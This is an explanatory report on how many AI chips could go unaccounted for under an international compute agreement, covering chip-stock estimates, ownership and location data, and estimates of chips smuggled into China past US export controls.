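# The tolerable share of unaccounted AI chips under an international compute agreement

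## What does it mean for an AI chip to be unaccounted for?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, built for training and running AI models. Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would limit the training of the most powerful models, and these drafts rely largely on counting AI chips and monitoring their use. The count will never be complete, because smugglers hide chips from the authorities, governments may leave buildings that hold chips off their lists, and firms scrap old hardware without keeping the paperwork.

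An AI chip is unaccounted for if it has left the factory and the verifying body can neither locate and monitor it nor confirm that it was destroyed. The unaccounted share is the number of these chips divided by the installed base, which is all AI chips delivered and still working, worldwide or in one country. Any agreement has to accept some unaccounted chips, and the share or number it accepts is its accounting tolerance. An agreement has a tolerance even if no clause states it, because other rules, such as an exemption for small owners, imply one.

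### Chips, operations and thresholds

An AI model consists mainly of numerical parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, for which AI chips have specialised circuits and large amounts of fast memory. Companies use the same hardware to run finished models, which is called inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, writes in the *Summary* of its verification research that most chips that run models can also train them, so an inspector who knows where a chip is still has to find out what it is doing.

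States would want such checks because a state that holds back alone could fall behind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust rivals to do the same. Chips are the easiest thing to check because they are physical, expensive and made in very few factories, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Code and data are harder to track because anyone can copy them almost for free. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a single training run over many sites, so a violator may not need one large, conspicuous building.

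The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic operations), and a chip's speed in FLOP/s (operations per second). An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Because chips differ in speed, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, bases the unit on dense 8-bit operations per second. By that measure, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips equal 126 H100e, while one of its newer Blackwell chips equals more than one H100e. A count of chips can therefore differ from a count in H100e by a factor of two or three.

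A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, or of computing speed, above which an agreement monitors or forbids an activity. It is a proxy for what a model can do, which is governments' real concern. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, uses compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

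Their draft supplies a small example of the arithmetic. The size of a training run equals the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the fraction of that speed in actual use, times the duration. Take 16 H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed:

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that rate, the 16 chips would take about a week to complete 10²² FLOP, the draft's threshold for monitoring training, and two years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP, its threshold for prohibiting training. 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Epoch AI puts 660,000 H100e at roughly 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of somewhat over 20 million H100e. The 16 chips are less than a millionth of that total, and the 100,000 are about 0.5%.

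### The outline of a chip-counting regime

Such a regime starts with an initial declaration, in which each party lists its existing chips and sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives parties 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100e, with its location, the type and quantity of its chips, and any serial numbers. Parties must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before they move chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Otherwise, a party could report chips as scrap and then repair them.

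Monitors follow new chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until a declared site installs them, and production stops wherever monitors cannot follow it. Tracking new chips looks manageable at present because the supply chain is narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a classification of enforcement methods, notes that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

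Once chips are at declared sites, the regime has to monitor their use. It can post inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power draw and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off.

Investigators then search for whatever the parties left out of their declarations. They can compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, study satellite images and electricity use, interview technicians, and protect whistleblowers. The purpose is to prevent a covert run, which is a training run that exceeds the agreement's limit and uses chips hidden from the verifying body.

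The search depends heavily on how well the factory controls work. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored site, investigators need to look only for chips that existed when the agreement began. The hidden stock would then be largest at the start and would shrink as chips wear out or investigators find them. If some new chips go elsewhere, the hidden stock can keep growing.

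Some unaccounted chips would be held legally. The same draft lets owners keep sets of up to 16 H100e in undeclared places, provided they do not pool or network them. These chips belong in the unaccounted share because no inspector is watching them. Someone who quietly bought enough of them could assemble a forbidden cluster, so the draft also asks parties to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales.

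### Four conditions that are easily confused

Reports of "missing" or "unknown" chips cover at least four different situations, and the number of chips depends greatly on which one the writer means.

Chips are often unattributed, meaning that outside researchers cannot identify their owners from public sources. Epoch AI infers ownership from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and puts the remaining chips in a category called "Other", for which it has no full breakdown. Many owners in that category are ordinary companies that have never published their purchases. An inspector with the seller's invoices could quickly identify most of them, or at least learn which reseller to ask next. The category is also a poor guide to illicit chips, because Epoch AI's ownership figures do not model smuggling into mainland China separately.

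Often, a chip's owner is also known when its location is not. A cloud company may disclose how much it spends on hardware without saying which buildings hold it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced most of the world's chips to a company but identified the facilities of only 15% of them, in an effort that covered only large sites. An agreement closes this gap by requiring owners to report addresses and then sending inspectors to check them.

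A chip can also be declared but absent when inspectors check. The nearest real case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of 50,000 chips comes to about 111,000 H100e, or roughly 0.5% of the world stock at the end of that year. Megaspeed had made no treaty declaration, so this comparison uses import records instead. No one has proved where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. An inspectorate would likewise know how many chips were absent, but would have to decide whether the cause was theft, bad bookkeeping or a secret programme.

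Finally, an owner or a government may never declare a chip at all, which leaves inspectors with no entry to check and no address to visit. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) calls detecting undeclared facilities a central challenge for such agreements, and judges the seabed a less likely hiding place than underground or disguised buildings on land. Sales records help to some extent. Scher and colleagues expect that classified government programmes, too, will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. If so, comparing sales with declarations would show that chips were missing from the declarations, but not where they were. The comparison would not detect chips from a production line that a state had kept secret from the start.

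For a regime with access to records, only chips missing from their declared sites and chips that nobody declared count as failures. An unpublished owner or address only limits what outsiders can learn. Treating all unattributed chips as hidden will therefore overstate the problem, perhaps many times over. Assuming that every chip with a known owner is accounted for could understate it, since a chip may have recently left its owner's building.

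### Why the evidence comes from export controls

No chip-counting treaty exists, so the best evidence on how chips become unaccounted for comes from US export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It tightened the rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The US lifted the H20 restrictions that July, after which China restricted imports itself. The US rules have given many people a strong reason to divert chips, which means moving them from a lawful or declared channel to an unlawful or undeclared one. Prosecutors and journalists have documented diversion through indictments, sales contracts and interviews with dealers, and it continues. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records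 and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions.

Chip smuggling is only loosely comparable to evading a treaty. China never agreed to the export controls, and dealers there can resell restricted chips without breaking Chinese law. No party declares its chips, and no international inspectors visit. Smuggling figures therefore show how well private networks evade one government's rules, but they are little help in estimating what a state could hide using its own agencies. Smuggled chips are also not necessarily unaccounted for. If China joined an agreement and declared the smuggled chips on its territory, inspectors could monitor them like any others. A chip that a company bought legally and installed in a secret military site would be unaccounted for,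 even though no one smuggled it.

### Three quantities to compare

Whether a given tolerance is safe depends on the number of chips that could be missing when the agreement begins, the number that investigators would find afterwards, and the number that a violator needs. The agreement holds as long as

chips missing − chips found in time < chips needed for a covert run.

Unaccounted-for chips matter most when one actor controls enough of them for a prohibited training run and can link them together. A hundred thousand chips scattered among ten thousand unconnected owners are a much smaller danger than the same number held by one government. The number of chips needed for such a run depends on where the agreement sets its threshold and how long the violator is willing to wait. Finding the chips helps only if it happens before the run is complete.

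Suppose 1% of the world stock at the end of 2025, about 200,000 H100e, were missing and investigators soon found half. If a single violator held the remaining 100,000 and could run them as efficiently as in the earlier example, it would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within three hours. It would need nearly four months to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which some other proposals use, so investigators would have that long to find the rest.

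## How many AI chips exist, and how many can be traced?

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so any figure for the world stock is an estimate. The main public source is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset linked to two others that cover who owns the chips and where the large data centres are. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, roughly half of them in that year.

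### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates their number from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data-centre computing products. It splits this revenue among chip models using remarks from the company's earnings calls, then divides each part by an estimated average price. The revenue was about $102 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and most of it came from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and its successor, the H200. Epoch AI assumes that these chips sold for $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. For the same revenue, the lowest price in that range implies 28% more chips than the highest.

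Estimates for other chipmakers use different methods. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so the TPU estimate is Google's estimated share of Broadcom's AI revenue divided by a chip price based on the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has said how many of its Trainium2 chips it has deployed. The Huawei estimate combines figures from outside analysts.

Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e, so the difference of 460,000 Blackwells comes to 1.15 million H100e. The model's higher Hopper count offsets 300,000 of that, so its total is about 850,000 H100e below Huang's, a gap equal to 4%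 of the world stock at the end of 2025. The true gap may be smaller, since some of the Blackwells could have been a slower version. Epoch AI is more confident in its figures for Nvidia than in those for any other chipmaker.

### The error range and the date

Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals for many of its individual estimates, such as the sales of one chip model in one quarter. Most of these intervals span a factor of about two. The total should be more accurate because errors in separate estimates partly cancel, although a wrong price for Blackwell chips would skew the estimates for several quarters in the same direction. The methodology gives the total as "~20M", without a range.

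Past corrections give a rough idea of how far off the current total could be. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data records that in March 2026 the estimate for Trainium2 fell from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon's disclosure. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100e, this removed about 730,000 H100e, nearly 4% of the world stock. In January, new assumptions about Google's production had raised the estimated computing power of TPUs by 36%. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data describes a third correction, made in April, to fix a mistake in handling Oracle's chips that had inflated the total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%. An error of 5 to 10% in the current total would therefore not be surprising.

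The total is also out of date, because it is for the end of 2025 and the stock is growing fast. Companies sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, judging by the figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales grew at that rate after 2025, the stock was close to 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. This is only an extrapolation, so the shares below use the end-of-2025 total.

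### Who owns the 20.2 million

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership data to work out how much of the stock has a known owner.

| Owner | H100e | Share of world stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 77.7% |
| China, not broken down by company | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 16.6% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

China and the other owners together hold about 4.5 million H100e, or 22% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this as well, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, or about 5% of the total.

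The numbers are labeled "chips", but they only make sense as H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data estimates that Chinese customers officially bought 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, and the sales data add about 710,000 H100e from Huawei. The total of 1.11 million almost exactly matches the figure for China. A count of physical chips would be at least twice as high. Huawei alone shipped about 1.25 million in 2024 and 2025, and analysts believe that Nvidia sold China about a million H20s in 2024.

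Seven companies appear to own the 15.7 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% in the last quarter of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100e. Elon Musk's xAI had another 550,000 and the cloud company CoreWeave about 850,000, for a total of 15.7 million.

Nobody followed these chips from the factory to a buyer, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from financial data. Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. This gives Microsoft a 21% share for 2025, while a separate calculation from Microsoft's spending gives about 18%. For the first three quarters of 2025, the difference amounts to roughly 200,000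 H100e, or 1% of the world stock. Choosing the lower figure would move that many chips from Microsoft to "other owners" on paper.

The figure for other owners is a remainder, so it absorbs errors of this kind. Smaller AI cloud companies, such as Nebius and Lambda, may own most of these chips. Government-backed projects own some of them. Such projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and the main customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Tesla has told investors that it had 120,000 H100e, or 0.6% of the world stock. China's 1.12 million excludes chips smuggled into the country, which are presumably counted under other owners too.

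These examples support the expectation that further tracing would shrink the 4.5 million, but the figure of one million is a guess. Koopmanschap and Barten give no calculation for it, and elsewhere they write that "hundreds of thousands to millions" of chips have no known owner. They use one million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is weak because a government could also hide chips that belong to a well-known company, and because the 20.2 million may be too low. The figure is probably far too high as an estimate of one cluster's size, since the million chips would be spread over many owners.

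### Where the chips are

The ownership data don't even show which country a chip is in, because American companies also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, covered 13 large sites in the United States. These sites held about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15% of the 15 million that chipmakers had delivered by then. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15% to the later total of 20.2 million, but 2.5 million is only 12% of that total.

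The coverage of Epoch AI's data-centre survey has since tripled. Its *Methodology* estimates that the survey covered 46% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide by 3 December 2026. In late November Epoch AI listed 96 sites, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The site with the most computing power, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds 1.1 million H100e, equal to 5.5% of the world stock at the end of 2025.

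The early figure was low mainly because the search had just begun. Researchers work from satellite images, permits and company statements, and sometimes find sites by accident. They found Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for a Meta one in a business park. Most sites in the survey are still in the United States, so large facilities elsewhere may be missing because nobody has looked for them yet.

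Known sites hold an estimated 46% of the computing power in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The share without a known address could therefore be from 21% to 70%. The range is so wide partly because the computing power at known sites and the worldwide total are both estimates. An agreement would also need national totals, because each government makes its own declaration. In October 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of national shares based on customs records.

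### What could make the total wrong

**Chinese production.** The research firm SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would make about 805,000 chips in 2025, while the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000 and the US Commerce Department 200,000. The Commerce figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had also been importing parts from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 530,000 H100e (90% interval 450,000 to 620,000). If Huawei made only 200,000, the estimated world total is too high by at least 370,000 H100e, or almost 2%.

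By contrast, leaving out some Chinese makers makes the total too low. Chinese firms delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. The sales data include about 910,000 of these, from Huawei and a smaller maker, Cambricon. The missing makers include Alibaba's chip unit, with 265,000, and Baidu's, with about 116,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. If the 740,000 untracked chips are about as fast as Cambricon's main product, at 0.26 H100e each, they add about 190,000 H100e, or 1% of the world stock.

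Future output is also uncertain, because Chinese firms may be holding parts for chips they have not yet built. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components notes that about 38% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024 fell into an "other" category. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new export controls. Even an exact count of Chinese chips would leave their H100e somewhat uncertain, since published speeds for Huawei's older model range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second.

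Epoch AI's data omit some AI chip makers outside China. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design, most of them slow, and Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups also make AI chips. Epoch AI believes that all the makers it omits, including Chinese ones, account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If so, its total is too low by less than about 2 million H100e.

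**Chips in transit or storage.** Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. The other 4 million, a fifth of the stock, were with server assemblers, on their way to customers, or waiting for a building with enough power. The total includes them, but a search of working data centres would miss them. The total excludes anything Nvidia has not yet sold or delivered. At the end of 2025 the company's inventory was worth $21 billion, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. An initial declaration that listed only data centres would miss both the 4 million chips and Nvidia's inventory.

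Sales data include chips that have since broken down or been scrapped, so they overstate the installed base. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years but calls the exact figures controversial. Owners decide when to scrap chips based on demand as well as wear. In estimating CoreWeave's stock, Epoch AI assumes that the company retired half of its 2022 chips during 2023 but will retire none in 2026, because older chips are still in demand.

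For now, retiring old chips can change the total only slightly. In the fiscal year that roughly matches 2022, Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from data-centre computing products, mostly from A100s at $10,000 to $15,000 each. That is around 750,000 to 1.1 million chips, or 240,000 to 360,000 H100e. If owners had scrapped all of them, the world stock would be less than 2% smaller. But under an agreement, old chips scrapped without proof of destruction could by themselves exceed a tolerance of 1%. The problem will grow when the 10 million H100e sold in 2025 reach the end of their three-to-six-year life, between 2028 and 2031.

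The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other makers, so they miss older chips that still work. These chips are slow and makers sold far fewer of them, so they add little in H100e. Counts of older chips can be very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that 200,000 to 1 million of Amazon's early chips were delivered in 2024. At about 0.2 H100e each, they equal 40,000 to 200,000 H100e, at most 1% of the world stock.

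**Gaming processors.** The data exclude graphics processors made for games, although some people train small models on them. Including them would probably raise the total only slightly, since close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data-centre products. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude them, but warn that new training methods that need less communication between chips could make consumer hardware more useful to a violator.

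Most of these errors make the total too low, so the true number of AI chips is probably above 20 million H100e.

### Why a small tolerance needs better records

Suppose inspectors believe the stock is 20 million H100e, and an agreement allows 1% of it, or 200,000, to go unaccounted for. If the true stock is 10% larger, the parties could declare the expected 20 million, let inspectors verify all of it, and still hide 2 million H100e, ten times the tolerance. An overestimate also does harm. If the true stock is 18 million and every party declares honestly, inspectors would search for 2 million H100e that do not exist and might accuse an honest government of hiding them.

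Subtracting declared chips from an estimated total can therefore enforce a 1% tolerance only if the estimate is accurate to well within 1%. The Trainium2 and Oracle corrections in early 2026 were each more than three times the 200,000 H100e in this example. Such estimates are accurate enough to track the industry's growth, but not to show that no chips are missing.

Inspectors could count chips much more accurately from the makers' own records, because makers know how many chips they shipped and don't have to estimate the number from revenue and a guessed price. If the records list serial numbers, inspectors can also check them against the serial numbers that the parties declare, instead of only comparing totals. For example, if a maker's records held 10 million serial numbers and the parties' declarations contained 9.95 million of them, inspectors would know which 50,000 chips to look for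 and the name of each chip's first buyer.

The few counts that makers have published suggest how much disclosure would help. Amazon's statement about Trainium2 corrected an error of 1.1 million chips. According to its annual report, Cambricon produced 127,673 units across all its product lines in 2025 and sold 117,436. An estimate based on sales would miss the difference of about 10,000 units.

The first buyer in a chip maker's records is often a server assembler, not the company that will use the chips. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year came from customers based in Taiwan, but Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from those customers was for chips meant for users in the United States and Europe. Inspectors would therefore also need records from assemblers and resellers. They would also have to agree on what counts as one chip. Huang's slide showed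 6 million Blackwells where Epoch AI counts 3 million, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.

A maker could also falsify its records. Inspectors could check Nvidia's records against TSMC's output and deliveries from the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. They would have fewer independent checks on a Chinese maker that used domestic factories and stockpiled memory, especially if the government wanted to conceal the output. The 90% interval for Huawei's production in 2025 is 170,000 H100e wide, nearly 1% of the world stock.

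## How many AI chips have been smuggled past export controls?

The most detailed public estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world stock of 20 million. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, or about 1.4% to 8% of the stock. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally legal.

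The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from diversion cases that prosecutors or journalists have described, and the other starts from the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China. In principle, both should give the same total, because every smuggled chip must leave a lawful channel abroad and then reach a buyer in China.

### The known cases

Epoch AI lists twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, and two of them account for about 90% of the computing power.

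| Case | Chips | H100e | Share of world stock, end of 2025 | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 0.70% | One guilty plea; two other men charged |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 0.55% | Criminal investigation; no charges announced by mid-November 2026 |
| Ten smaller cases | 29,000 | 28,000 | 0.14% | Mostly allegations and press reports |
| Total as published | 157,000 | 282,000 | 1.4% | |

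The rows don't add up exactly because many of the figures are rounded.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send restricted servers to China. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that this sum bought 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, a Blackwell model. But prosecutors give a value for deliveries to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. At the same average price and mix of models, that is about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e (0.14% of the world stock).

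One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea confirms that the scheme existed, but not that it involved $2.5 billion of servers. Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

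The case also shows how a physical count can go wrong. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China when Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummies before a Commerce Department inspection. At the typical eight chips per server, an inspector who accepted even 2,000 of the dummies as genuine would have counted 16,000 chips that were not there, or at least 16,000 H100e if the servers were labeled as containing H100s or newer models.

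Megaspeed is known to have imported 136,000 chips, but Nvidia catalogued only 86,000, leaving 50,000 (37%) unaccounted for. Some of the missing chips may have been in storage rather than smuggled. If a fifth of the imports were not yet running, as with AI chips worldwide, that could explain about 27,000 of them. But the import figure is a minimum, so the gap could also be larger.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025, according to the Department of Justice (2026), which now leads a criminal investigation. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that same month. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed then imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips, as reported by Stanciuc (2026). At about $34,000 each, the average price of its known imports, that would be 23,000 chips, or roughly 50,000 H100e (0.25% of the world stock). Some of them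 may already be included in the 136,000 figure, which runs to November 2025. If Nvidia did stop selling to Megaspeed, the chips came from other sellers or from earlier orders, and a list of Nvidia's current customers would not have revealed these imports.

Malaysia's trade ministry has spent months examining whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported its hardware but has not reached a finding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The prime minister says there is no evidence that any of it left the country. Megaspeed denies smuggling. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the census lists serial numbers, it could establish how many chips are missing.

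Some restricted chips did turn up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*, in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, reports that the server maker Gigabyte traced serial numbers from the site to shipments it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. This is much better evidence than a gap between totals, but the loan documents that revealed the chips describe only one rack of 72 chips, equivalent to about 180 H100e, and one other server.

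The ten smaller cases range from six chips, carried by a student, to about 10,000, sold by the Singaporean company Aperia. Singapore's prosecutors have since alleged that two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025, which is about 7,300 chips at eight per server. The best-proven number is from the case of the company Hao Global, where a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China, less than 0.01% of the world stock.

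The list excludes attempts known to have failed, some of them large. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of them restricted, for $170 million in October 2023, and later another 500. Both deals failed, the first because of a seller's compliance checks. Counting them would have added nearly 9,000 chips that never left the seller.

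### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI first reduces the list to allow for doubtful cases. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then applies a further discount, with a median of 80%, for exaggerated or false reports. Finally, it divides what is left by a detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that prosecutors or journalists have learned of, which has a median of about 25%.

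The midpoints of these ranges give a rough version of the calculation:

106,000 (Supermicro) + 56,000 (Megaspeed) + 28,000 (others) = 190,000 H100e

190,000 × 0.8 ≈ 152,000 H100e

152,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI instead draws every input at random from its range and repeats the calculation many times. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100e (2.6% of the world stock), with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

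The detection rate matters more than anything else in the model, and its range is unclear. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. With the other midpoints held fixed, the total changes as follows:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e | Share of world stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 7.5% |
| 25% | 610,000 | 3.0% |
| 60% | 250,000 | 1.3% |
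| 80% | 190,000 | 0.9% |

Changing this one input from 10% to 80% reproduces almost the whole of the published interval.

No one has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on research into other crimes, which found detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier shipments from records. That seems reasonable and fits the Supermicro case. Tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they miss by auditing a random sample of returns, but no one has published a similar audit of chip buyers.

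Assuming the same detection rate for all cases is also a strong simplification. A scheme worth $2.5 billion has many more participants and shipping records than a dealer with a few hundred chips, so it is probably more likely to be discovered. If investigators had found 60% of the volume in schemes the size of the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases but only 10% of the rest, the total would be about 440,000 H100e, or 2.2% of the world stock, instead of 610,000.

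The unresolved Megaspeed case has a similarly large effect, because the model scales up the number of chips counted as smuggled. At a 25% detection rate, the total is 430,000 H100e if none of the missing chips reached China and 785,000 if all of them did. The difference of 355,000 is 1.8% of the world stock and three times the number of H100e in dispute.

### Counting dealers instead

The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It follows a model by Grunewald and Fist (2025) in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

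Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found about as many in their own search. They estimate that the true number could be half or double that, from 38 to 150, since some sellers have no chips or run several shops, while others don't advertise. They assume each dealer sells 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year.

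The ranges are so wide that the geometric mean is a better middle value than the ordinary average. It gives about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that only about 82% of chips pass through dealers, because some companies arrange their own smuggling, and this raises the total to around 146,000.

Sales per dealer are the weakest part of the estimate. The news reports Grunewald and Fist combined give an average of about 200 chips per dealer a year, which is the bottom of the range they chose. At that rate, 75 dealers would sell 15,000 chips a year. They extended the range much higher because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the biggest dealers may avoid publicity. They also acknowledge that large orders are more likely to make the news. Most of the estimated total therefore depends on a few very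 large dealers, about whom little is known.

Online listings offer a partial check. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards on three Chinese websites. Sellers who stated their stock averaged about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as single cards, which implies a total of 98,000 chips in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist consider these data unreliable because some listings are probably fake and large deals rarely appear on public websites. A Chinese start-up founder guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China that year.

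For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to 20 to 200 dealers because fewer reporters counted them. It also allows for much bigger dealers between April and July, when the United States blocked sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips in that period, and that one company sold nearly $400 million of them. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e (0.2% of the world stock). That conversion depends on whether the newspaper used the manufacturer's price or the resale price, which can be up to twice as high.

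Over both years, the dealer calculation gives about 700,000 H100e (3.5% of the world stock), with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end of the interval is high because the model multiplies two very uncertain numbers.

To combine the two calculations, Epoch AI takes a weighted average of their random draws, with more weight on the known cases because indictments give specific quantities. The result is 660,000. This is above 615,000, the midpoint between the two medians, even though the weighting favors the calculation with the lower median, because both sets of draws include some very high totals that pull the averages up. Averaging also narrows the interval, since very high draws from the two calculations seldom coincide.

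This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two calculations are unrelated, but some of the evidence overlaps. Both calculations use five of the twelve known cases. Some of the chips in the Financial Times report may also have come from the Supermicro servers, which were popular on the black market. The range should therefore probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

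### Why the estimates differ

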